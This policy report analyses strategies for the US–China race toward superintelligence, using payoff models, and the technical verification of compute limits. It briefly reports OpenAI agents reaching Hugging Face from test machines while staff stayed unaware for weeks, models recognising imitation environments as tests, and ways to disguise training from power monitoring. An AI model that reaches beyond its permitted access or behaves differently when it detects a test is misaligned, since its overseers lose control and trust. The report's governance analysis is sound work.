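Katzke and Futerman accept these premises for the sake of argument, then show that they make a race extremely dangerous. A decisive advantage requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But a sudden jump leaves little time to learn how to control the system. The advantage would also have to cancel out nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would have a strong reason to attack before the project is finished.

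Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal American research, the United States loses its lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to use force. China might not use force if it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. Even a clear American victory would give a few people enormous power over their own country.

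In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and many of its benefits to take years to turn into products or weapons. If he is right, arriving first is worth much less than advocates of racing think.

Racing makes most sense if progress is fast enough to give the winner a decisive lead and the winner can still keep control. That combination is possible, but no one has good evidence for it. Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that accelerating could also make relations between the great powers more stable by bringing clarity sooner. Perhaps it would, but a state that learns it is losing might be tempted to attack.

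Keeping a general technological lead is a more modest aim, and it doesn't require racing to superintelligence. Segal would pursue it through strong relations with the AI companies and rules that support innovation, and warns that politicising those relations would slow innovation and reduce foreign trust in American technology.

### When a race is a dilemma and when it is a problem of trust

Supporters of racing often say that restraint is naive because the other side will race anyway. Whether the other side will race depends partly on how dangerous a race is. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The model assumes that exactly one of them will build AGI, defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military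 tasks.

Suppose building superintelligence first is worth 10 points and coming second is worth 2. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 6 points on average. A country that races against a careful rival wins three times in four, so it averages 8 points and its rival averages 4. If either country races, both also lose c points, the expected harm from a disaster such as loss of control. The table lists the American score first.

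| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US is careful | c = 1: 6, 6<br>c = 4: 6, 6 | c = 1: 3, 7<br>c = 4: 0, 4 |
| US races | c = 1: 7, 3<br>c = 4: 4, 0 | c = 1: 5, 5<br>c = 4: 2, 2 |

When c is 1, winning is fairly safe and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by racing whether China is careful (7 points instead of 6) or races (5 instead of 3). The same is true for China, so both race and get 5 points each, although each would get 6 if both were careful.

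When c is 4, the United States does best to be careful if China is careful, because racing would earn it 4 points instead of 6. It should race only if it expects China to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because both countries prefer that neither races, but each needs enough confidence that the other will hold back.

Even an unlikely disaster can change the game. If it would take 40 points from each country, a 2.5 percent chance gives c = 1 and a 10 percent chance gives c = 4. The game changes at 5 percent, where c = 2. For a disaster ten times as bad, which is how a government might reasonably regard extinction, it changes at 0.5 percent.

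The trust does not have to be complete, either. If c is 4, the United States should be careful when it thinks China is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If c is 8, the threshold falls to 25 percent. With Katzke and Futerman's own illustrative numbers, it is about 11 percent, after correcting two payoffs that are in the wrong order in their table. An agreement can therefore work with imperfect inspections, provided both governments really fear the disaster.

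That condition is hard to meet. If China thought c was 1 while the United States thought it was 4, China would race regardless, and the United States would then do better by racing too. Governments therefore have good reason to share evidence about AI's dangers with a rival, even when the evidence is embarrassing.

Governments could also make second place more valuable through a binding agreement to share the benefits. If c stays at 1 and the agreement raises the value of second place from 2 points to 7, racing against a careful rival is worth 8.25 points and mutual care is worth 8.5. The game is then no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that trusts its rival to be careful does better by being careful too.

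A country that fears extinction may still decide to build superintelligence. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance it would lose control of its own system and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, building looks like the smaller risk. If an agreement can bring the chance of a Chinese system below 10 percent, not building looks like the smaller risk.

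*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a bleaker game, in which both countries end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared risks that accumulate over time. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated rounds. In their model, repetition can help if careful development brings greater benefits than racing in the years before AGI, though investors in today's AI companies would probably say that it doesn't.

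These games leave out a lot, including domestic politics and companies that disagree with their governments, and they don't establish the value of c. But they show that rivalry alone doesn't guarantee that "China will race anyway," because that depends on what both governments believe about the danger.

### Deterring rivals by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by methods ranging from cyberattacks that covertly spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in roughly this position, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival whether or not the rival could control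 it.

To keep the arrangement stable, governments would spy on each other's AI projects and prepare ways to disrupt them. They would also spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Hendrycks and colleagues would combine this with tight controls to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists, and with more chip manufacturing at home.

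Deterrence of this kind works only if a rival's project is visible, open to attack and worth attacking. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, by RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), disputes the proposal, and Mazarr's later essay sets out their main objections.

He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to strike. The Hugging Face incident supports his view. OpenAI's staff failed for weeks to understand what agents on the company's own computers were doing, and a foreign spy agency would know far less. An acceleration driven by better software might also happen inside existing data centres, with no change visible by satellite.

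Mazarr also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection is weaker against covert sabotage, since a saboteur can ruin a training run without destroying every data centre. But the developer could restart the run, so sabotage might delay it by only a few months.

The most serious objection is that sabotage risks war. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM instead depends on striking before the rival finishes. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other with near paranoia and may mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance.

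Hendrycks and colleagues point out that leaders have considered such attacks before, as when the United States seriously thought about crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964. One case proves little, but this one shows restraint at least as much as willingness to strike.

MAIM is more convincing as a warning than as a policy. Katzke and Futerman make a similar prediction from the opposite side of the debate, and cite a war game in which states that were losing an AI race regularly turned to military force. Governments therefore have to protect their own data centres whether or not they intend to threaten anyone else's. They also need a way to find out, before anyone retaliates, whether a failed training run was caused by an attack or an accident.

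### Hedging

RAND researchers have developed several strategies for governments that don't know which of these predictions is right. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could get through the transition however it unfolds. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it.

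Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is similar but involves more diplomacy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, improve their intelligence gathering, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of the effort would go into making society resilient, through stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice at working without normal systems. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little.

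RAND's "Freedom of Action" strategy, published in September 2026 as *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, is broader. According to the summary in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), it covers seven possible strategies, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global moratorium and, if everything else fails, hardened settlements where some people could survive. The right choice among them depends on five uncertainties.

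| Uncertainty | How the answer would change policy |
|---|---|
| How close is serious danger? | If it is close, buy time and build defences |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist? | If not, restrain or suppress development |
| Can states agree to restrain themselves? | If not, only coercion could impose limits |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | If not, nobody can dictate terms to the world |
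| Can a state suppress other AI programmes? | If not, a country that holds back can't stop one that doesn't |

Until the answers are clearer, the United States would keep its options open by funding safety research and ways to verify agreements, finding out what computing power exists at home and abroad, training regulators, reforming its security agencies and writing crisis plans. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stresses that this would be expensive. He thinks current American policy looks more like pure acceleration, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on brakes.

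Critics can fairly say that hedging avoids the choice. Companies keep developing AI while officials gather information, so a hedge with no deadline becomes a race by default. Officials can reduce this danger with an if-then commitment. For example, a president could promise that if AI completes half of a leading company's research with little supervision, he or she will decide within 30 days whether to seek a joint slowdown. In August, AI was already completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research this way.

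Some hedges also rule out other options. Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack, while Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be able to see into data centres. Hidden computers are safer from missiles but much harder for treaty inspectors to count. A government that disperses its chips now may make a later agreement unworkable, so officials should prefer protections that leave the chips countable, such as stronger buildings, spare power supplies and better cybersecurity.

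### Delaying by agreement

Support for slowing AI development grew quickly in the second half of 2026. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary. In September, Amodei called for slower improvement in capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis gave more cautious support, but the White House pushed back, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026).

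In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown agreed among today's leading companies could also protect them from newer competitors, which is another reason for governments to set the terms.

The usual objection to delay, that it helps rivals, is right about a country that slows down alone. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and works at half speed while China continues at full speed. After a year, China has caught up, and America has gained six extra months for safety work. A country acting alone can gain only as much time as its lead, and it ends up with no lead. Six months could still be valuable if researchers knew how to use them, but a longer delay requires an agreement.

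AI 2040's *Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes such an agreement in detail. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to put off superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, after which they all advance slowly together under common safety rules. The two countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". The AI Futures Project recommends this plan but doesn't expect it to happen.

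They believe that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years, that nobody will keep control of it in a race, and that even a well-controlled system would give a tiny group power over the world. Making research public is meant to address both dangers by letting other countries see what each company is doing and preventing any company from using the pause to pull ahead in secret.

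However, publishing research openly would also help a state that was cheating with hidden chips. If the agreement collapsed, dozens of companies would be near the frontier instead of a handful, and the next race could be worse than the one the agreement had stopped. Chips accumulated during the delay would also make it faster. The arrangement for destroying compute is presumably meant to discourage this, but it brings back some of the danger in MAIM. A written agreement would at least define violations for both sides, which MAIM doesn't.

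Another weakness is that a deal in 2029 may be too late if superintelligence could arrive within a year. In the scenario, the deal succeeds "only in the nick of time". Plan A says it would be better for governments to act sooner. Preparing would mean starting talks, drafting rules on openness and developing ways to inspect data centres, which negotiators need before they can promise inspections.

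Delay also causes deaths if it holds back medicine. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. An 11-year delay would probably lead to many such deaths. The number depends on whether the agreement still allows less powerful AI to speed up medical research, as Plan A's gradual approach seems to. A government has to weigh those deaths against the chance of a catastrophe that could kill far more people, and estimates of that chance vary enormously.

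### Prohibiting superintelligence

ControlAI, which has been briefing legislators in Britain and elsewhere, wants a ban on superintelligence. So does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's position is the title of a 2025 book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On this view, it hardly matters who wins the race, because nobody knows how to control what the winner would build.

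Goertzel, who has worked on AGI for decades, calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect". But the case for a ban doesn't require the thesis to be certain. In the two-country game, a 10 percent chance of disaster was enough to make mutual restraint better for both sides. A permanent ban requires stronger grounds than a temporary one because it also gives up any benefits a safe superintelligence could bring.

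Governments that accepted the argument would stop their own companies from developing AI beyond a measurable threshold, set well short of superintelligence, and negotiate for other governments to do the same.

Opponents say nobody could enforce such a ban. Katzke and Futerman respond by drawing on research into why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying without exposing its other military secrets. Agreements work best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and plays little part in the wider economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need huge data centres and nobody would yet depend on it.

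Events since 2024 have made this less convincing. Frontier companies do research on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers, and they can quickly move computing power between uses, as OpenAI's researchers did after the company restricted its Astra models in August. Inspectors would have to tell forbidden research from permitted work inside the same company.

Better software would make enforcement harder every year, a problem that Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. By Chan and colleagues' figure, recent software progress has doubled training efficiency every 4.5 months. At that rate, efficiency would double eight times in three years, and a project that needs 256,000 chips today would need 1,000. A treaty that covered only the largest data centres would soon miss the projects that mattered. Governments would have to lower the ban's threshold regularly or restrict research on algorithms,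 which would be far more intrusive.

Deciding how to respond to cheating is just as difficult. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think such force would rarely be necessary, because informed and rational governments would see that cheating was against their own interests. That is too optimistic about leaders who think the danger is exaggerated, as many intelligent people do. Such leaders would still see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, and only a real chance of being caught and punished would deter them.

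Some developers would probably evade a ban, but that isn't a decisive argument against it. A secret project with a few thousand chips would progress more slowly than an open one with a million, giving other countries more time to notice it. Evasion is a stronger objection to a ban that only democracies observe. ControlAI's campaign would achieve most if national laws first restricted the experiments that are dangerous whoever runs them, then took full effect once other major AI powers had accepted similar limits.

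### What middle powers can do

Countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands can't win a race to superintelligence or credibly threaten to sabotage American or Chinese projects. It is in their interest to make the race less dangerous and losing it more tolerable, and they have some influence over both.

Some countries other than the two superpowers control essential parts of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea dominates the memory they need. Together these countries could ask buyers to accept tracking of advanced chips, which would help any future agreement. Cutting off supplies to force the superpowers into a treaty would be much riskier, because Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security and either superpower could retaliate.

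Countries that host foreign data centres can also set conditions, such as access for inspectors and a legal power to switch off a dangerous workload. Under MAIM a large data centre is a military target, so Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build far from cities applies to hosts as well as owners.

Middle powers could supply the inspectors too. Neither the United States nor China would want the other's engineers inspecting its most advanced laboratories. A team from countries without a frontier AI company might be able to confirm that a state was keeping its promises while passing on much less of what it saw. Britain's AI Security Institute has experience testing frontier models, but China may consider Britain too close to the United States to be neutral. Singapore or Switzerland might be more acceptable to both, but would have to build the expertise first.

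Middle powers can also draft an agreement before the superpowers are ready to negotiate, as participants in the Canadian workshop suggested. The draft could include a fund or guaranteed access to advanced AI for countries that hold back, which would raise the value of coming second in the race. A treaty among middle powers alone would do little to limit American or Chinese projects, but its text could still save months of negotiation if an alarming incident suddenly made both governments willing to talk.

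Countries outside the race still need to prepare at home. They can't control when a crisis begins, so they have more reason than most to protect their hospitals, power grids and government networks. Jackson's argument that resilient countries may eventually overtake early leaders is most encouraging for middle powers.

### What each strategy assumes, and what all of them need

| Strategy | Speed | Danger | Trust between rivals |
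|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Sudden enough for the first to gain a lasting lead | The winner can keep control | None |
| Deter by sabotage | Fast enough to frighten rivals, slow enough for them to notice and act | High if any state pulls far ahead | Little, but each must understand the other's warnings |
| Hedge | Slow enough to change course | Uncertain | Some, and perhaps more later |
| Delay by agreement | Superintelligence may be near, but there is time for a deal | High in a race, lower with more time | Enough to accept inspections |
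| Prohibit | Possibly sudden, so development must stop early | Very high, whoever builds it | Enough to accept inspections for as long as the ban lasts |

People who disagree about all three columns can still want many of the same preparations. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) aims to move the debate towards these shared preparations and concrete plans, including enough stability between rival powers for other work to continue.

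Even a government determined to win the race needs the power to stop a model at home, and a direct line to its rival so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. A government that wants a ban still has to defend its infrastructure against anyone who violates it and against existing models. Protecting model weights is useful even under Plan A's open research, because a thief could run a stolen model outside the agreement.

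| Preparation | Strategies that need it |
|---|---|
| Government staff who can test frontier models | **All five** |
| Knowledge of where advanced chips are and who uses them | **All five** |
| Protection of model weights against theft | **All five** |
| Legal and technical power to stop a dangerous model at home | **All five** |
| A crisis line between rival governments | **All five** |
| Infrastructure that can withstand AI-enabled attacks | **All five** |
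| Public money to speed up frontier development | Racing; some versions of deterrence and hedging |
| Means of sabotaging foreign AI projects | Deterrence; possibly delay or prohibition, against cheats |
| International inspections | Delay and prohibition; hedging needs the methods ready |

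## Technical studies: whether limits on AI development can be verified

Delay and prohibition both depend on inspections. The AI company staff who asked the US government in July 2026 for help with pacing AI wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Technical researchers mostly agree that the tools are lacking now, but are more hopeful about the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort.

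### Why chips are the usual handle

Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build a frontier model, and compute is by far the hardest to copy or conceal. An algorithm fits on a memory stick, while a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings full of power and cooling equipment. Inspectors can count these chips, and few companies can make them. Girish Sastry and other researchers set out a compute-based approach to verification in 2024, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls compute one of the most promising areas for verification.

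Several trends are making chips less useful for verifying limits on AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending Plan A, says the price of computing power falls by 30 percent a year, or about half every two years. Better software reduces the number of chips needed for a given result even faster, and a treaty that only froze the world's stock of chips would not stop software from improving.

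Smugglers have also moved many chips out of official view. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. C4ADS (2026), which traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million. At $40,000 each, that would buy only a few hundred chips, so investigators can document very little of this trade shipment by shipment.

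Developers may also learn to train large models across many small sites. The largest successful attempt so far reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that the method will work well, in which case inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

### How many hidden chips would matter

Suppose a state wants to secretly repeat a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run project might achieve half of that in practice:

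operations per chip per day = 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁹

chip-days needed = (5 × 10²⁶) / (4.3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 11.6 million

| Hidden H100s | Time to finish the run | Time after two more years of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 years | 49 years |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 3 years | 29 days |
| 64,000 | 6 months | 4 to 5 days |
| 660,000 | 18 days | 10 hours |

The right-hand column assumes that better software halves the compute needed every 4.5 months, the recent pace in Chan and colleagues' growth model, and that the hidden project obtains the improvements. The column helps explain why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents in an unmonitored facility, a limit that otherwise looks unreasonably strict.

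A stock of 64,000 chips, which would cost about $2.6 billion, is a reasonable test for a verification system because it could finish the run in six months, before a slow investigation had got far. A run ten times as large, which may be closer to what a cheat would want now, would need 640,000 chips for the same period. That is almost exactly Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled compute, though many separate buyers probably hold those chips, so a secret project would first have to gather them.

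*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's AI compute. Readers discussing *Additional research for Plan A* quote the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. Such a project could repeat the 2025 run in about eight days. Because its share of the world's compute would be so small, it would be most dangerous if everyone else were holding back. The co-author puts the chance that a secret project overtakes AI development under the agreement, or comes close enough to force the other parties to act, at around 20 percent.

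### Finding hidden chips

A state with 64,000 chips could hide them at a secret site, or keep them in a declared data centre and lie about their use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a cheating state will choose whichever is less likely to be detected, so excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if nobody looks for hidden ones. They outline six layers of checks, each of which should eventually work without the others: features built into chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Simpler measures such as satellite images would support these checks.

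| Check | What it measures | Who has to cooperate | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location checks | Who holds each chip, and where | Chipmakers, buyers and host states | Partly in force for some American exports |
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling and other outward signs of a data centre | Nobody | In use |
| Inspectors and cameras | Number of chips, tampering, hidden rooms | Host state and operator | Long established for nuclear weapons, only designed for AI |
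| Power meters | Patterns in a site's electricity use | Operator | Simulated |
| Workload records | Data going in and out, and whether the declared work explains it | Operator | Pilots under way |
| Features built into chips | The code and data a chip has used | Chip designers and manufacturers | Exist, but not securely enough |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know | Employers and host state | Established in other fields |

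A full register would track every advanced chip from the factory to its destruction, and inspectors would ask to see a random sample. Suppose a state has registered 2 million chips, roughly China's total at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI's figures, and has secretly moved 64,000 of them. Each chip in the sample has a 3.2 percent chance of being missing, so a sample of 100 would include at least one missing chip 96 percent of the time. But if the state smuggled in the 64,000 chips before the register began, they would never have been registered, and sampling would not reveal them. Inspectors would have to trace them through old sales records, which might work for many of them.

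Chips could also report their own location so that inspectors wouldn't have to visit, but this would require features inside the chip, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Some of the paperwork for a register already exists. Astral Codex Ten notes that American rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to check customers' identities and physical security and to send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. The rules accompanied a decision to sell certain chips to China.

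Critics have called Plan A's chip rules the start of a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten compares them to the American rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and admit inspectors while most other people notice nothing. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, so the rules could exempt consumer devices. The comparison is fair for now, but it will become less so if software progress keeps lowering the number of chips needed to train a powerful model, because inspectors would then have to visit universities and small businesses as well.

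Satellites can observe data centres without anyone's permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses two case studies to examine how well images can track a data centre's construction and operation. A single site with 64,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would need about 90 megawatts, and its grid connection and cooling equipment would be hard to disguise. Baker and colleagues warn that a state could avoid detection by building underground or underwater, or by spreading the chips over many smaller sites. Those measures would raise the cost and involve more contractors, any of whom might reveal the project.

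Of the ways to verify limits, inspections could achieve the most with the least new technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes visits modelled on the START nuclear treaties, in which inspectors would count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. Inspectors could also check a building's design during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that nobody can add a hidden room. These measures would not reveal what the chips are computing.

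### Checking what known chips are doing

During training, thousands of chips calculate together, exchange results and start again, so a site's power use rises and falls in a fairly regular pattern. Customers' requests don't produce the same pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a data centre in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) and developed a method that tracks the training pattern as it drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

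The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding a training run. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle enormously. At its most extreme, this hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also took 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result, which would stretch a six-month run to roughly 12 to 22 months. Given that delay, anyone trying to evade the limits might do better to hide the chips.

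These results come from simulations, and real data centres are messier. False alarms are also a practical problem. A test run every five minutes with a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. The day-long test has a rate of only 0.1 percent, which would produce one false alarm every ten days across 100 sites. But inspectors cannot use a power meter to tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

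To verify limits on AI development, inspectors need records of the work itself. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to keep such records without revealing a company's secrets. Devices called network taps copy the data that passes between computers and turn each record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the company has to bring the matching records to an isolated facility, where computers repeat the calculation and report only what both sides agreed to disclose, such as whether the company ran an approved model.

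Inspectors can keep costs down by checking a random sample of records. If they check one record in 10,000, a company that has falsified 50,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping detection. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps where a data centre connects to the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one. Recording everything that passes between individual chips is much harder, because engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware.

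Even good records can fail to reveal reinforcement learning, because a model attempting huge numbers of tasks looks much like a model in ordinary use. A company could generate the attempts on monitored chips, then use them to improve the model on a much smaller hidden cluster. Plan A would make this harder by limiting the data each rack of chips can exchange and regularly wiping the rack's memory. In an early test by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, wiping one rack took about 24 hours, which is too slow for a busy data centre.

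Limits on research are harder to check than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors review the code and data for permitted training runs to check that the runs don't use forbidden methods. But inspectors could find it hard to recognise improvements in training data, and the reviews would not cover research in secret data centres. Baker and colleagues also caution that a state can obey a technical rule perfectly and still build something dangerous if the rule is badly chosen.

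Prototypes now exist. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes Amodo's own pilot, which combines network taps and recalculation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment on racks of H100 servers. The site is more informative than a company demonstration because that team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. These tests use only a few racks, far fewer than a data centre with 64,000 chips would need.

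Chips could also keep the records themselves. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could sign a certificate for each job listing the code and data the chip used. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets inspectors test a model without seeing its weights. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined. These could be the most precise of all the checks, since inspectors would not have to infer a chip's activity from outside.

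Attackers have often broken such features. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who defeated an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. A rival state would have far greater resources and might control the factory. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after sale, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For existing data centres, separate monitoring devices are the better investment.

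### People who might talk

A secret project needs staff as well as chips. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini, and the lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 percent. As AI takes over research, fewer people will know about a project, so whistleblowing will become a weaker check.

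States could introduce a whistleblowing programme quickly, since it needs almost no new technology. Inspectors would meet employees regularly in person, accept reports only on agreed subjects and perhaps offer rewards. Whistleblowing works worst against a government that picks loyal staff, watches them closely and punishes anyone who talks. Interviews have the same weakness. National intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but they may be unable to show other countries their evidence.

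Spies and whistleblowers offer the best chance of detecting the run on the 64,000 smuggled chips at a secret site. If the same chips were in a declared data centre, power meters and workload records would be much more likely to expose it.

### Protecting model weights

Checks on training would not reveal the theft of a finished model's weights, because the thief has no need to train a model. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a US commission in April that China's motive to steal was growing because leading models had begun to offer a tactical advantage in hacking. Anthropic had not made Mythos publicly available, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The AI companies also had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, which made them even more attractive targets.

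The size of a model's weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the company limited all outgoing data to one megabit per second, the copy would take about three months. A research cluster might manage with such a limit, but a data centre that serves millions of customers could not. The limit also would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

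Inspection equipment could be used to steal data, so Cankaya's design gives the company a copy of everything the taps send out, which it can check for stolen data. Publishing research could also help secret projects. The Plan A co-author guesses that these projects could use 38 percent of all AI progress if companies published their research and kept only weights and some data secret, compared with 7 percent under the tightest secrecy. A government that wants research to be public therefore has to be more confident that it can find hidden chips.

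### Isolated facilities

In July OpenAI's agents could reach Hugging Face only because their test computers had some route to the internet. An air-gapped facility has no cable or wireless link to the outside. Baker and colleagues describe one for verification, in which inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the company whose secrets are inside controls everything that leaves. The company's guards search staff for storage devices, supervise the screens and, if necessary, surround the room with metal to block radio signals. Harack and colleagues propose a similar data centre that both sides have checked, where each side could run confidential tests on the other's models.

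The same kind of building would suit dangerous tests of hacking ability. Its main drawback is a lack of realism, since a model may recognise an imitation of the internet as a test. Companies would therefore still need careful trials in ordinary conditions, but only after a model had passed the isolated tests.

Information also has to leave the facility. In the stricter versions of Plan A, auditors and researchers would spend long periods in isolation, and in the strictest version they would periodically send out a single yes or no. This would protect secrets very well, but the public would learn almost nothing about the reasons for a decision that might affect everyone.

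### Pausing a data centre's work

Frontier companies can pause training voluntarily, as OpenAI did with some of its models after the July breach. A government-ordered pause requires operators and officials to settle the details beforehand, including who can give the order and which work it covers.

One workable procedure might be for the operator to block new jobs, save the current state of the training run, disconnect the cluster from the network and then power down the chips. Inspectors would use the power meters to confirm that the chips stay idle. Because a run can resume from its saved state, a false alarm would usually mean losing days of progress rather than the whole run. Stopping a model that serves customers is harder, so operators need a list of the work they would move elsewhere first. The shutdown order should also cover any chips it frees.

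Under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in the other's data centres remotely. Astral Codex Ten says that cruder kill switches would be enough until the technology is ready. One method, offline licensing, makes chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new authorisation code. It would also give a rival or a hacker a way to cripple a country's economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Even so, it would be safer to begin with a switch that people on site operate under inspection.

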